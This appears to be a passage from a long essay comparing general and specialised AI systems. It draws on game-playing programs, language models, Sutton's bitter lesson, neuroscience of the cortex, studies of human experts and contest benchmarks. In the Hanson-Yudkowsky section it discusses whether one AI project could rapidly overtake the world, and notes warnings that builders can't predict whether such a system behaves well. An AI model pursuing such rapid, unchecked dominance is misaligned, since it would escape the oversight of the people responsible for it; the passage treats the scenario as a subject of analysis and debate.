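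| MuZero (2019) | The rules when looking ahead, which it replaced with a model it had learned | A real game to practise on, the legal moves in the current position |

The rules of a board game provide a perfect simulator, in which a program can play millions of games at no risk, and an exact way to determine who has won. AlphaZero therefore automated the work that remains once somebody has defined the task and built an accurate simulator. A generator would have to obtain an environment and a score for each new domain, and domains such as hospitals and greenhouses have no equivalent rules to supply them.

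The chess match was also uneven in hardware. AlphaZero ran its network on special-purpose chips, as well as using the kind of processors Stockfish ran on, and 5,000 special-purpose chips had generated its practice games during training. In 2020, after AlphaZero's general method had shown that learned judgement of positions was better than hand-written judgement, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. They designed it to run quickly on an ordinary processor and combined it with their own highly tuned, chess-specific search. Stockfish has since repeatedly won the leading championship for chess programs.

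DreamerV3, which appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in *Nature* in 2025, was a much broader test of fixed settings. Danijar Hafner and his colleagues ran it on more than 150 tasks in eight groups, including Atari games, simulated robots and the building game *Minecraft*. DreamerV3 learns a model that predicts what will happen after each action, then practises inside that model. To cope with different scales of reward, it compresses each number x to

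sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which turns 1 into 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and 1,000,000 into 13.8. Large rewards remain larger than small ones, which DQN's clipping did not achieve, but they no longer swamp everything else.

With a single configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed methods that experts had tuned for each group of tasks. It was also the first program to learn without human examples how to collect diamonds in *Minecraft*, which takes many steps, such as making a pickaxe and smelting iron. The team had, however, made blocks easier to break than in the ordinary game. DreamerV3 is probably the best evidence from this period that one learning algorithm can work in many domains without redesign, but it trained a separate network for each task, and people still supplied the environment and the rewards. Its successor, Dreamer 4 (2025), used recordings of human play to learn to collect diamonds without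 practising in the game.

### Gato and shared weights

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind network that used one set of 1.2 billion weights to perform 604 tasks, including chatting, playing Atari games and stacking real blocks. Its designers converted words, patches of images, button presses and the positions of a robot's joints into one kind of numbered token. Gato read a sequence of these tokens and predicted the next ones, such as the next words of a caption or the next movement of a robot arm.

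On more than 450 of these tasks, Gato reached at least half of an expert's score. This is a low bar, and customers who could use a specialised system would rarely accept it. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same design trained only on Atari data did so on 44. Both interference between tasks and limited capacity may contribute to this gap, since Gato had to fit hundreds of other tasks into the same weights. Sharing weights across tasks did no visible harm in block-stacking, where Gato succeeded about 50% of the time with unfamiliar shapes and an earlier specialised method succeeded 49% of the time.

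Gato acquired its control skills mostly by imitating recordings of other agents, many of them specialists that first had to be built and trained by reinforcement learning. Its developers thus made a general system from specialists, the reverse of a generator, which would produce specialists from a general system. Robotics researchers soon found a richer starting point in models trained on text and images from the web. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) began with such a model, which gave it some ability to recognise the objects in front of it before it also learned to produce robot movements.

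### From fine-tuned copies to prompts

Language models made shared weights far more useful. Their main training task is to predict the next word, or part of a word, in existing text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answer. A network that predicts well has to pick up grammar, facts and some patterns of reasoning, because these help it guess what comes next. This is a form of self-supervised learning. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning for acquiring generic knowledge, because large sets of reliable labels often don't exist outside carefully prepared benchmarks.

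OpenAI's first GPT model (2018) had 117 million weights and learned from about 7,000 unpublished books. Developers added a small output layer and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. These copies set new records on 9 of 12 tests. In the notation used earlier, each specialist was A(W, labelled data), and the common core now included the pretrained weights W as well as the algorithm A. Every new task still required labelled data and a training run.

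GPT-2 (2019) could do some tasks without fine-tuning. Given an article followed by "TL;DR:", an internet abbreviation that often comes before a summary, it produced a rough summary. GPT-3 (2020), with 175 billion weights, could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without any change to its weights. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task. A fine-tuned copy of BERT, an older and much smaller model, scored 69.0, but the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Prompting was convenient, but customers who cared most about accuracy still had good reason to fine-tune.

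Developers still fine-tuned models, but for a different purpose. In 2022, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models to follow instructions in general, using answers that people had written or ranked. Human raters preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original model with 175 billion. Developers could now do this training once for a very wide range of tasks, and users could specify a task by describing it. If the model could already handle the task, adapting it took a paragraph of instructions instead of a training project. When adaptation is this easy, a shared core needs to serve very few tasks to justify the effort of building it.

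In late 2024, developers also began to train language models heavily by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. This applied the game players' method of trial and error to models that already had a great deal of human knowledge. The method works best where a program can check the answer, so it still partly depends on the kind of clear rules that games provide.

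### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton (2019) drew on the earlier part of this history to argue that general methods that use more computation work best in the end, by a large margin. His examples come from four fields. In chess, massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Search and self-play had similar success in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

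Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling price of computation. During a typical project, a researcher's computing power hardly changes, so adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the program in ways that make the extra power harder to use.

Suppose hand-written knowledge helps a program as much as 100 times the computing power would. If the computing power available for the same money doubles every two years, a rival program without that knowledge catches up in about 13 years. If the power developers use doubles every six months, because they also spend more, the rival catches up in a little over three years. This calculation assumes that the benefit of the knowledge stays fixed and that the knowledge can't be added to the rival program. Stockfish's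 history shows that these assumptions don't always hold.

He therefore recommends building in only methods for discovering the world's complexity, chiefly search and learning, and leaving out people's ideas about space, objects or symmetry. But the successful image networks in his vision example still assumed that a pattern should be treated the same way wherever it appears in an image. So his advice is best understood as a preference for weak assumptions that keep working as data and computing power grow.

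Many people have treated large language models as the greatest success of Sutton's "bitter lesson", but he disagreed in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He granted that the models use enormous amounts of computation, but said they also take in enormous amounts of human knowledge. He objected that they imitate what people write, have no real goal in the world, and don't learn from what happens after they act. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and is eventually surpassed.

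AlphaGo Zero's victory over AlphaGo is a precedent for what Sutton expects, and reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a partial step in the direction he favours. But Go is the easy case, because a program can generate unlimited experience very easily. Nobody has trained a system from scratch on its own experience and obtained anything like a language model's breadth, so Sutton's expectation is still a forecast.

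Goldfeder and colleagues criticise today's language models on different grounds, arguing that errors compound when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of being wrong and no error can be corrected, a text of n tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. Models now finish programming jobs that involve far more than 10,000 tokens, so the assumption that errors are independent and permanent must be badly wrong for those jobs, in which a model can run its code and correct mistakes when it fails.

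Goldfeder's group is more persuasive on the bitter lesson itself. They accept it, but distinguish building in knowledge about a domain from concentrating on that domain. AlphaZero's chess network contained almost no human knowledge of chess, yet it trained only on chess. Similarly, AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped some of the geometric machinery built into the previous version, but it still predicts only the structures of biological molecules. Most of the winners in Sutton's examples were specialised systems produced by general methods, so the examples don't show that one network should do everything. The group adds that many AI milestones came from focusing intensely on one domain.

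A history of successes is also a poor guide to how often general methods succeed. Suppose researchers tried 20 general methods in each of four fields, and one worked in each field. A history of the winners would contain four successes for general methods, although 95% of the attempts had failed. Researchers rarely publish their failures, and people forget most of the ones they do publish. Sutton claims that the eventual winners were general, which could be true even if nearly all general methods failed. A developer choosing a method today needs to know its odds of success, and Sutton's examples don't provide them. The examples also come from fields with clear scores and plenty of data or simulated practice, where learning has an advantage.

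Computing power grew throughout the period, which makes it harder to credit the progress to the methods themselves. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective on a debate about the future of AI, the computation used to train machine-learning systems doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times. This is consistent with Sutton's lesson, which is about which methods benefit from such growth. But we can't tell from the record whether the same methods would have won if computing power had stayed fixed, or would keep winning if its growth slowed.

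### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts in 2008, and in person in 2011, mainly about whether a single AI project could go within weeks from being unnoticed to being more capable than the rest of the world. The answer depended largely on whether powerful AI would come from a few general insights or from a vast stock of detailed content. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange.

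Hanson used "architecture" for a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" for its many small, modular ones. He thought content mattered much more. He argued that a better-planned city in the desert wouldn't empty New York, because New York's value comes from having many people there doing many specific things. Even twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by only about a million, which he thought was far too little for one project to overtake the world. Yudkowsky guessed in 2011 that about ten major insights were missing, and pointed out that humans had outcompeted every other species through a fairly small change in brain architecture.

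Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed sharply about Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible, and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if Lenat was right. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless label and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that scrambling every word a person heard or spoke would ruin that person's conversation too.

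As Hanson replied, the test is unfair to anything that works through language, but Yudkowsky was right about Cyc's prospects, and Cyc contributed nothing to modern language models. These models do depend on a huge amount of human knowledge, as Hanson had said AI would. They acquired it by predicting text, which neither man had proposed.

Yudkowsky was wrong about how much neural networks would achieve. In 2008, he described telling someone that he was "emphatically not" using them, because ignorance of how a system works can't be what makes it work. He also listed ways people avoid having to understand intelligence, including buying a computer as powerful as the brain and running the best neural-network algorithms on it. Developers have since made a lot of progress with something close to that plan. But Yudkowsky had also warned that the builders of such a system couldn't predict whether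 it would behave well, and the success of neural networks doesn't refute this.

Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models have come much closer to this than he expected, using a simple design that handles translation, programming and many other tasks. He could fairly answer that human writing is hardly raw data. In the same exchange, he said that AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated content, and internet text turned out to be a way to do that.

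AlphaGo Zero revived the argument in 2017. Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* counted the program as evidence for his side. It had become stronger after discarding centuries of human knowledge of Go, and one laboratory had built it from a simple network without a market of companies supplying specialised parts. Yudkowsky admitted losing money on a bet against the speed of the original AlphaGo's progress, because events were more extreme than even he had expected.

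Hanson answered that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperformed humans at particular jobs, such as sorting lists and fitting lines to data, and that this was one more. In his experience, most software problems still required complicated combinations of tools. He argued that an AI able to do most of the work in an economy would need a range of abilities more like a nation's than a single product's, so progress on one game was little evidence of how such a system would develop.

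AlphaGo Zero is good evidence for Yudkowsky on the narrow point that a simple method can make accumulated human expertise unnecessary where a perfect simulator exists. Hanson was right that it didn't test breadth. The systems that later achieved breadth count against his expectation of many separate tools, but they achieved it by absorbing an enormous amount of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero was therefore a poor guide to these general models in the respect Yudkowsky emphasised most, its ability to do without human expertise.

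*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges Hanson's predictions slightly better overall, partly because he recognised the importance of hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a roughly human-level mind could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson thought that AI advanced when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously, which fairly describes much of the following decade. Some commenters on the retrospective objected that new algorithms mattered too, since the transformer is a simple idea and people could have gone far with it on 2008 computers. Present machines don't show whether a much more efficient algorithm exists, but anyone who had relied on Yudkowsky's view would have been very surprised by how much computing power developers came to need.

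The two men also disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they had learned, which bears on the value of a common core. Yudkowsky expected sharing to be hard even between systems with the same architecture, because each would form its own concepts and in effect think in a private language. Hanson expected sharing to become easier as designs converged on standards, as they have in most industries. According to the retrospective, Hanson was right about this too, and about the related claim that improvements to one system's algorithms would spread to others. Most leading systems now use transformers, developers reuse pretrained networks for new tasks, and averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same model can combine their abilities.

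Several commenters thought this was too generous to him. Averaging generally requires networks that started with the same weights and shared their early training, so it doesn't work for most pairs of large language models, and companies often train a new model without reusing the old one's weights. Sharing is therefore easy among models descended from one trained model, but much harder between systems that different teams built separately. Training one system on another's outputs can still transfer some of what the other learned, but each transfer requires a new training run. Hobbyists, for example, have trained versions of Meta's LLaMA models on text generated by GPT-4.

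## Brains and human experts as evidence

Neurologists, pianists and plumbers started with roughly the same kind of brain, and many of them could have trained for one of the other jobs. People are therefore the usual example of one general learner that becomes many specialists. In this comparison, a baby's brain is a general learning algorithm, like DreamerV3 but able to learn a far wider range of tasks, and trained adults are the specialised systems it produces. Some parts of the comparison are stronger than others.

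### One circuit for the whole cortex?

Different areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, handle vision, hearing, movement and much of what people call thinking. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all these areas consist of copies of one small circuit, a column of cells running through the depth of the layer. On his view, an area handles vision or hearing because of what it connects to. He wrote that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". *The life of the cortical column* traces part of his case to counts that found about 110 cells in a small cylinder of tissue wherever researchers sampled the cortex.

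Jeff Hawkins, an entrepreneur who studies the brain, concluded in his 2004 book *On Intelligence* that Mountcastle had found a common algorithm for the entire cortex. As Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out, Mountcastle claimed only that the columns process information in similar ways. Similar circuits can compute different things, just as two identical computer chips can run different programs.

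Evidence has also gone against the uniformity itself. Even the early counts had an exception, the first visual area in primates, with about 270 cells per cylinder. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex of humans* reports that more recent work has not supported a standard circuit. In macaques and marmosets, for example, one common type of cell has small, simple branches in the first visual area and larger, more complex ones in later visual areas. The columns are also hard to find. In one example from *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, 90% of the connections went to cells more than a tenth of a millimetre away from the narrow column. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* still defends a repeated circuit, but only for the sensory cortex, because there is evidence that the frontal cortex computes differently. A family of related circuits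 seems more likely than one circuit copied everywhere.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT changed the input to a piece of cortex to test what it could learn, which cell counts can't show. In an ordinary ferret, signals from the eye and the ear reach the cortex through separate relays in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. The researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the auditory relay, which then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, by Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, reported that when the animals had grown up, this cortex contained groups of cells that responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle. The groups formed a map similar to the one in normal visual cortex, but less orderly.

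In a companion experiment, published in 2000, the group tested whether the ferrets could see with this cortex. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds. Then they showed lights in the part of the visual field that reached the brain only by the new route. The ferrets responded as if they had seen a light, not heard a sound. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made no significant difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex ruined their responses to light. The ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones through the new route, though their vision was less sharp than normal. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur said that the environment does not "write on a blank slate".

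The ferret surgery is strong evidence that one piece of sensory cortex can learn to use two very different kinds of input, but weaker evidence that any piece of cortex can learn anything. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, point out that the visual and auditory areas already have similar circuits, and that nobody knows whether the surgery would have worked with the frontal cortex. They also argue that noticing a light requires only a generic ability to detect signals, which the auditory cortex already had. Telling stripes apart requires a little more, but it doesn't show that the ferrets used the new map of angles.

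Makin and Krakauer go further and argue that brain areas never take on a truly new kind of computation, even after injury or the loss of a sense. A well-known objection is that some children who have a stroke in the left half of the brain around birth go on to speak normally, and scans show activity in the matching areas on the right. But those areas are also active during language tasks in people without brain damage, and early damage on the right can impair language too. Most babies who have such strokes are left with lifelong disabilities, which is hard to explain if any part of the young cortex can take on any function.

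Blindness is a harder case for Makin and Krakauer. The visual cortex of blind people becomes active when they read Braille, and in one experiment, disrupting it with magnetic pulses doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer reply that the pulses spread beyond their target, and that most of the activity is in higher visual areas, which seem to handle several senses in sighted people too. They discuss selected examples rather than the whole literature, so although they have shown that many famous cases have a more modest explanation, they haven't shown that the stronger kind of change never happens.

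Their account still implies that the brain is quite general, because a circuit that performs the same operation on sights and sounds is a general learner over a limited range. Engineers get something similar when they turn sound recordings into pictures of their pitches over time and train an image network on them. This works because sounds and photographs share some structure.

### Mental tests and mental modules

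People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as defining words and rotating shapes in the head. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a general factor, which he called g, contributes to performance on every test. In a broad set of tests, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation between people.

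Correlations between people's scores on different mental tests could come from a general ability, g, but they could also arise without one. If g has a correlation of 0.7 with each of two tests, and the tests have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Suppose instead that there is no g, only 100 small and unrelated abilities, and that each test draws equally on a random 50 of them. Two tests then share about 25 abilities, and their correlation is about 25/50 = 0.5. Godfrey Thomson made this kind of objection in 1916, and the correlations alone can't settle it. They also describe differences between people. If poor nutrition harms many separate mechanisms at once, people's scores will rise and fall together even though no single mechanism is responsible for performance on all the tests.

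Several theorists have argued that the mind consists largely of separate mechanisms. In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that perception and language depend on modules, fast systems that each handle one type of input and can't use the rest of what a person knows. For example, in one familiar illusion, the arrowheads on the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal even after you have measured them. Fodor did not extend this to reasoning in general, since almost anything a person knows may be relevant to what they should believe.

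Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of specialised mental mechanisms to reasoning. They relied partly on a puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. When the rule is an abstract one about letters and numbers, usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly. When it is a rule such as "anyone drinking beer must be over 18", often about three quarters do. Cosmides and Tooby attributed this difference to an evolved mechanism for catching cheats. Critics have replied that people may have learned to reason about permissions of all kinds, or that the wording of the beer rule makes violations easier to think of.

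Cosmides and Tooby also argued that a learner with no built-in guidance would face too many possibilities, and that success in choosing food has little in common with success in choosing a mate. This is a good argument for inductive bias, but a single learner could have that bias, and a module in an adult brain may have been learned. Reading, for example, is too recent for evolution to have built a mechanism for it, yet practised readers can't look at a word in their own language without reading it.

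### How narrow are experts?

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, reserve the word "intelligence" for a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, with little energy, using ideas that people can easily adapt to new problems. They call this doing "more with less". Their main example is the inverse square law. Someone who understands that gravity falls to a quarter when the distance doubles can apply the same idea to electric forces and sound. A calculator contains many efficient methods but cannot turn one into another. Krakauer and colleagues deny that a gifted mathematician is just a vast collection of calculators.

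Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that this standard would exclude most of what people do, because human experts mainly accumulate narrow patterns. He begins with a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak, in which people had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that would also harm healthy tissue at full strength. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. The participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of his army along different roads. When the story came as part of a memory task, only 3 of 15 people found the solution, and perhaps only one of those had noticed the connection. In another experiment without a hint, 35–43% found it. When the researchers told people to use the story, 100% succeeded in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another.

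The conditions varied between experiments, so the gap only roughly measures how much the hint helped. People seem to have been much better at using the analogy than at finding it. This supports Kilov's argument that recognising the right analogy takes knowledge of the field, but it also supports his opponents, since one sentence of instruction made such a difference. Krakauer and colleagues cite an experiment in which spoken instructions gave people, within minutes, a pattern of brain activity that monkeys acquired only through long training.

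Kilov collects similar results from several professions and games:

| Who took part | What they did | Result, as Kilov reports it |
|---|---|---|
| College students | Applied a method from a gardening problem to problems about band members and cookies | 50–68% succeeded, even after the researchers told them which numbers matched |
| College graduates | Answered everyday questions about economics | Those who had studied economics did no better than the rest |
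| Surgeons | Used a simulator of keyhole surgery | Neither years of practice nor number of operations predicted their scores |
| Radiologists | Searched *Where's Waldo?* pictures | No better than non-experts |
| Chess experts | Recalled pieces on random boards | Most of their usual advantage disappeared |
| Bridge players | Played under arbitrary new rules | The more expert the player, the harder it was to adapt |

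The classic result comes from chess. A strong player can remember a castled king, its rook and the three pawns in front as one familiar group instead of five pieces. Randomly placed pieces form few such groups, so the player's experience is of little help in remembering them.

Some of the other results are less informative. Kilov also cites a study in which surgeons' scores on a simulator were a poor guide to their work on patients, but the simulators may have been poor copies of surgery. Most of these studies also measured how well people did at one time, not how quickly they could have learned. Neurologists do badly on heart cases, but a neurologist retraining as a cardiologist would probably need much less time than an accountant would.

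Kilov's account of genius is weaker. Garry Kasparov beat an opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess in 1998, but only drew 3–3 with him a month later, when both players used computers to help with tactics. Kilov infers that Kasparov's superiority rested mainly on pattern recognition and rapid calculation. Six games are weak evidence for that, and they can't show whether his remaining skill was a stock of patterns or something more general.

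He also suggests that scientists who make repeated breakthroughs may just be lucky. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, he says, about ten will get at least 15 heads. (The correct figure is about 207, which helps his point.) He cites evidence that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their papers. But that could be true even if some scientists were consistently much better than others.

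Kilov concludes that AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", perhaps millions of separate modules, each excellent at one thing, with no shared principles. He argues that if we call human experts intelligent despite their narrow skills, we should call such a collection intelligent too.

That is a fair conclusion about performance, but it leaves out how people acquire their narrow skills. A person learns them one after another with the same brain, which a frozen collection of modules can't do. Human experts also share a language, common sense and years of schooling, so a cardiologist can explain a problem to an engineer. His evidence is therefore compatible with a general learner that produces specialists. He also grants that discoveries like the inverse square law are real cases of broad transfer.

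### Is Magnus Carlsen bad at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues also think people are specialised, but for a different reason. They accept that people can learn a remarkable range of things but deny that the range is general. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player ever. He shows how far a person can adapt to chess, but writing a program that easily beats him is no longer especially difficult, so he is good only by human standards. They argue that walking feels easy and chess feels hard because evolution prepared people only for walking.

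The example shows that there is a low limit on how well people can play chess, not that human learning is narrow. A learner that could reach a mediocre level in every field would be very general, even though it would lose to a specialised program in all of them. Evidence of narrowness would be tasks that a machine can learn from the same experience but that people can't learn, or learn much less well than other tasks of similar difficulty. Remembering a million random digits might be one such task.

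Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as another task that animals do much better than people. But Makin and Krakauer mention that some blind people find their way around obstacles by sound alone. These people are much worse at it than bats, but they learned a useful amount even though evolution did not shape people for echolocation as it shaped bats. "Specialised" seems a fair description of how good people can get at different tasks, but it fits less well for which tasks they can take up. Much of the quarrel between LeCun and Hassabis came from treating these as the same question.

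### What one species can tell engineers

Brains prove that a single physical system can learn to talk, cook and do algebra, but not that it can do so without preparation. The human genome has about three billion letters, which could hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 17,000 for every bit. The genome is therefore too small to specify each connection, and much of the detail has to come from growth and experience. But 750 megabytes is ample room for strong assumptions about objects, faces and speech. Those assumptions were selected over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and an engineer who wants a machine to learn as quickly as a child needs a source for their equivalent, perhaps pretraining.

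Goldfeder and colleagues also use biology to argue for specialisation. They argue that an organism with traits for many environments never has the best combination for any one of them. This is less of a problem for software, because a computer can load a different set of weights for the next task, while an animal can't swap its body.

Kilov explains the narrowness of experts with a similar idea. A pocketknife can open a bottle of wine, but never as well as a proper corkscrew, which is useless for nearly everything else. He also notes that many pocketknives include a corkscrew. That suggests a third arrangement, one general tool with specialised parts, which neural networks can develop in training.

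We can't tell from human careers how much specialisation a machine would need, because people have limited time to learn. If mastering a profession takes ten years and a working life lasts forty, nobody can master more than four. If lack of time is the only reason human experts are narrow, a machine that trains on many fields in parallel could avoid the problem. But skills might also interfere with each other, as the old rules seem to have done for the bridge players, and then a network with shared weights could have the same trouble. Researchers can enlarge a neural network and repeat its training, which they can't do with a human expert.

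## Direct comparisons of general and specialised systems

Several research groups have given a general model and a specialised system the same task and compared their scores. The scores show which system was better at that task when tested. The reason is harder to determine, because the systems usually differ in age, size, training data, number of attempts and access to other software, as well as in how specialised they are.

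### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three OpenAI systems. The first, o1, was a language model trained to reason at length before answering, and it could run code to check its work. To make the second, o1-ioi, OpenAI trained o1 further on hard programming problems and added a hand-designed strategy for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The third, o3, was newer and more general, and had no such strategy.

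The IOI divides each problem into subtasks and allows 50 submissions per problem. For each subtask, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had written, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. A formula tuned on earlier contests then chose which to submit. In the live 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Fifty programs picked at random would have scored about 156.

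OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with the same limit on submissions. It generated about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. They scored 395.64 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. When a fast program was hard to verify, o3 often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs, a check it had picked up in training.

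In simulated contests on Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 earned a rating of 1673. Extra training on programming raised this to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the published tests raised it to 2092, and the full hand-designed strategy raised it to 2214. Specialising o1 therefore added 541 points, just over half of them from simply filtering out the failed programs. An early version of o3, the next general model, reached 2724 without a hand-designed strategy, 510 points above the specialised o1.

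This is good evidence that a new general model can overtake a specialist made from an older one, but much weaker evidence that specialising had stopped being useful. OpenAI had given o3 more reinforcement learning, and the version it tested on the olympiad problems also had newer training data. The paper doesn't test o3 with the contest strategy added. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, a general model with public weights, to gold-medal level on the 2025 contest using a similar strategy of generating, grouping and ranking programs. Hand-designed strategies evidently still helped some models.

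### Mathematics

Two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 out of 42 on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof writes computer-checkable proofs in the formal language Lean. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning, and it trained on tens of millions of formal problems. For the hardest questions, it also generated many variants of each question and trained on them before answering, in effect producing an even more specialised system for each one.

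People had to translate the questions into formal language first. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, but AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of the others. Human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the contestants' time limit and without using a formal prover.

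The 2024 and 2025 scores come from different exams. Google had also given its model a collection of good solutions to learn from and some general advice on olympiad problems, so the model was somewhat specialised. Specialised provers had also improved by 2025. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that produces Lean proofs, solved five of the six problems that year, as many as the general models did. The general models' clearest advantage over AlphaProof was that they needed no translation and took far less time.

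By September 2026, a general model could solve nearly all the problems in one of the hardest published tests. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new flagship model, reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of maths problems with answers that a program can check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. OpenAI's table of results doesn't include a specialised prover, so it doesn't show how one would have scored. OpenAI also reported that Astra had helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

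### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle sets that François Chollet started in 2019 to test how well a system handles novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver gets two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. In the second set, ARC-AGI-2, at least two untrained people solved each puzzle.

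In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) tested a very small specialist, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. TRM has 7 million weights. It keeps a draft answer and working notes, both stored as numbers, and repeatedly runs the same two-layer network over them to revise the notes and then the draft. It scored 7.8%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro (4.9%) and OpenAI's o3-mini (3.0%) but below xAI's Grok 4 (16.0%) and a system built around Grok 4 for these puzzles (29.4%).

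TRM took much less computing to train than any of these rivals, at about three days on four data-centre chips. But it was trained on up to a thousand altered versions of each ARC puzzle, and its final answer was the most common one across the versions. Its 7.8% score also took more computing than the official contest allows. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports a score of 6.67% on hidden puzzles within the contest's limits.

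The same algorithm also learned Sudoku and mazes, with a separate network for each. One version solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus but no mazes. Another version, which combined information across the grid differently, solved 74.7% of the Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes. So the designer still had to suit the algorithm to the domain. DeepSeek's general model R1, reasoning in text, solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. This is weak evidence about what general models can do with tools, because a Sudoku solver is a short program that many of them could write and run.

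General models have since scored far higher than TRM on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, which runs the contest, was Claude Opus 4.5, at 37.6%. OpenAI's September 2026 table lists GPT-6 Astra at 95.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 90.4%. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) improved on TRM's published score by only 0.5 points, to about 8.3%. On the Sudokus, however, they report that a successor that makes many attempts in parallel reached 98.75%. The rules of Sudoku are always the same, which may be why these specialised models kept improving at it.

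The comparison looks different when computation is limited. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest's winner, NVARC, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. NVARC builds on a method that trains a network further on each new puzzle's examples, producing a separate specialist for each puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro, a general model, scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54% at $31 with software from the company Poetiq that made it check and revise its answers. The general model and NVARC took different hidden tests, so only large gaps between their scores mean much.

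*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a self-published 2026 paper by Case and Danger, describes a specialised program with no neural network. The program searches for short rules, guided by hand-built pattern detectors. Case and Danger report that it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, so these two quite different specialised systems each solved some puzzles that the other missed.

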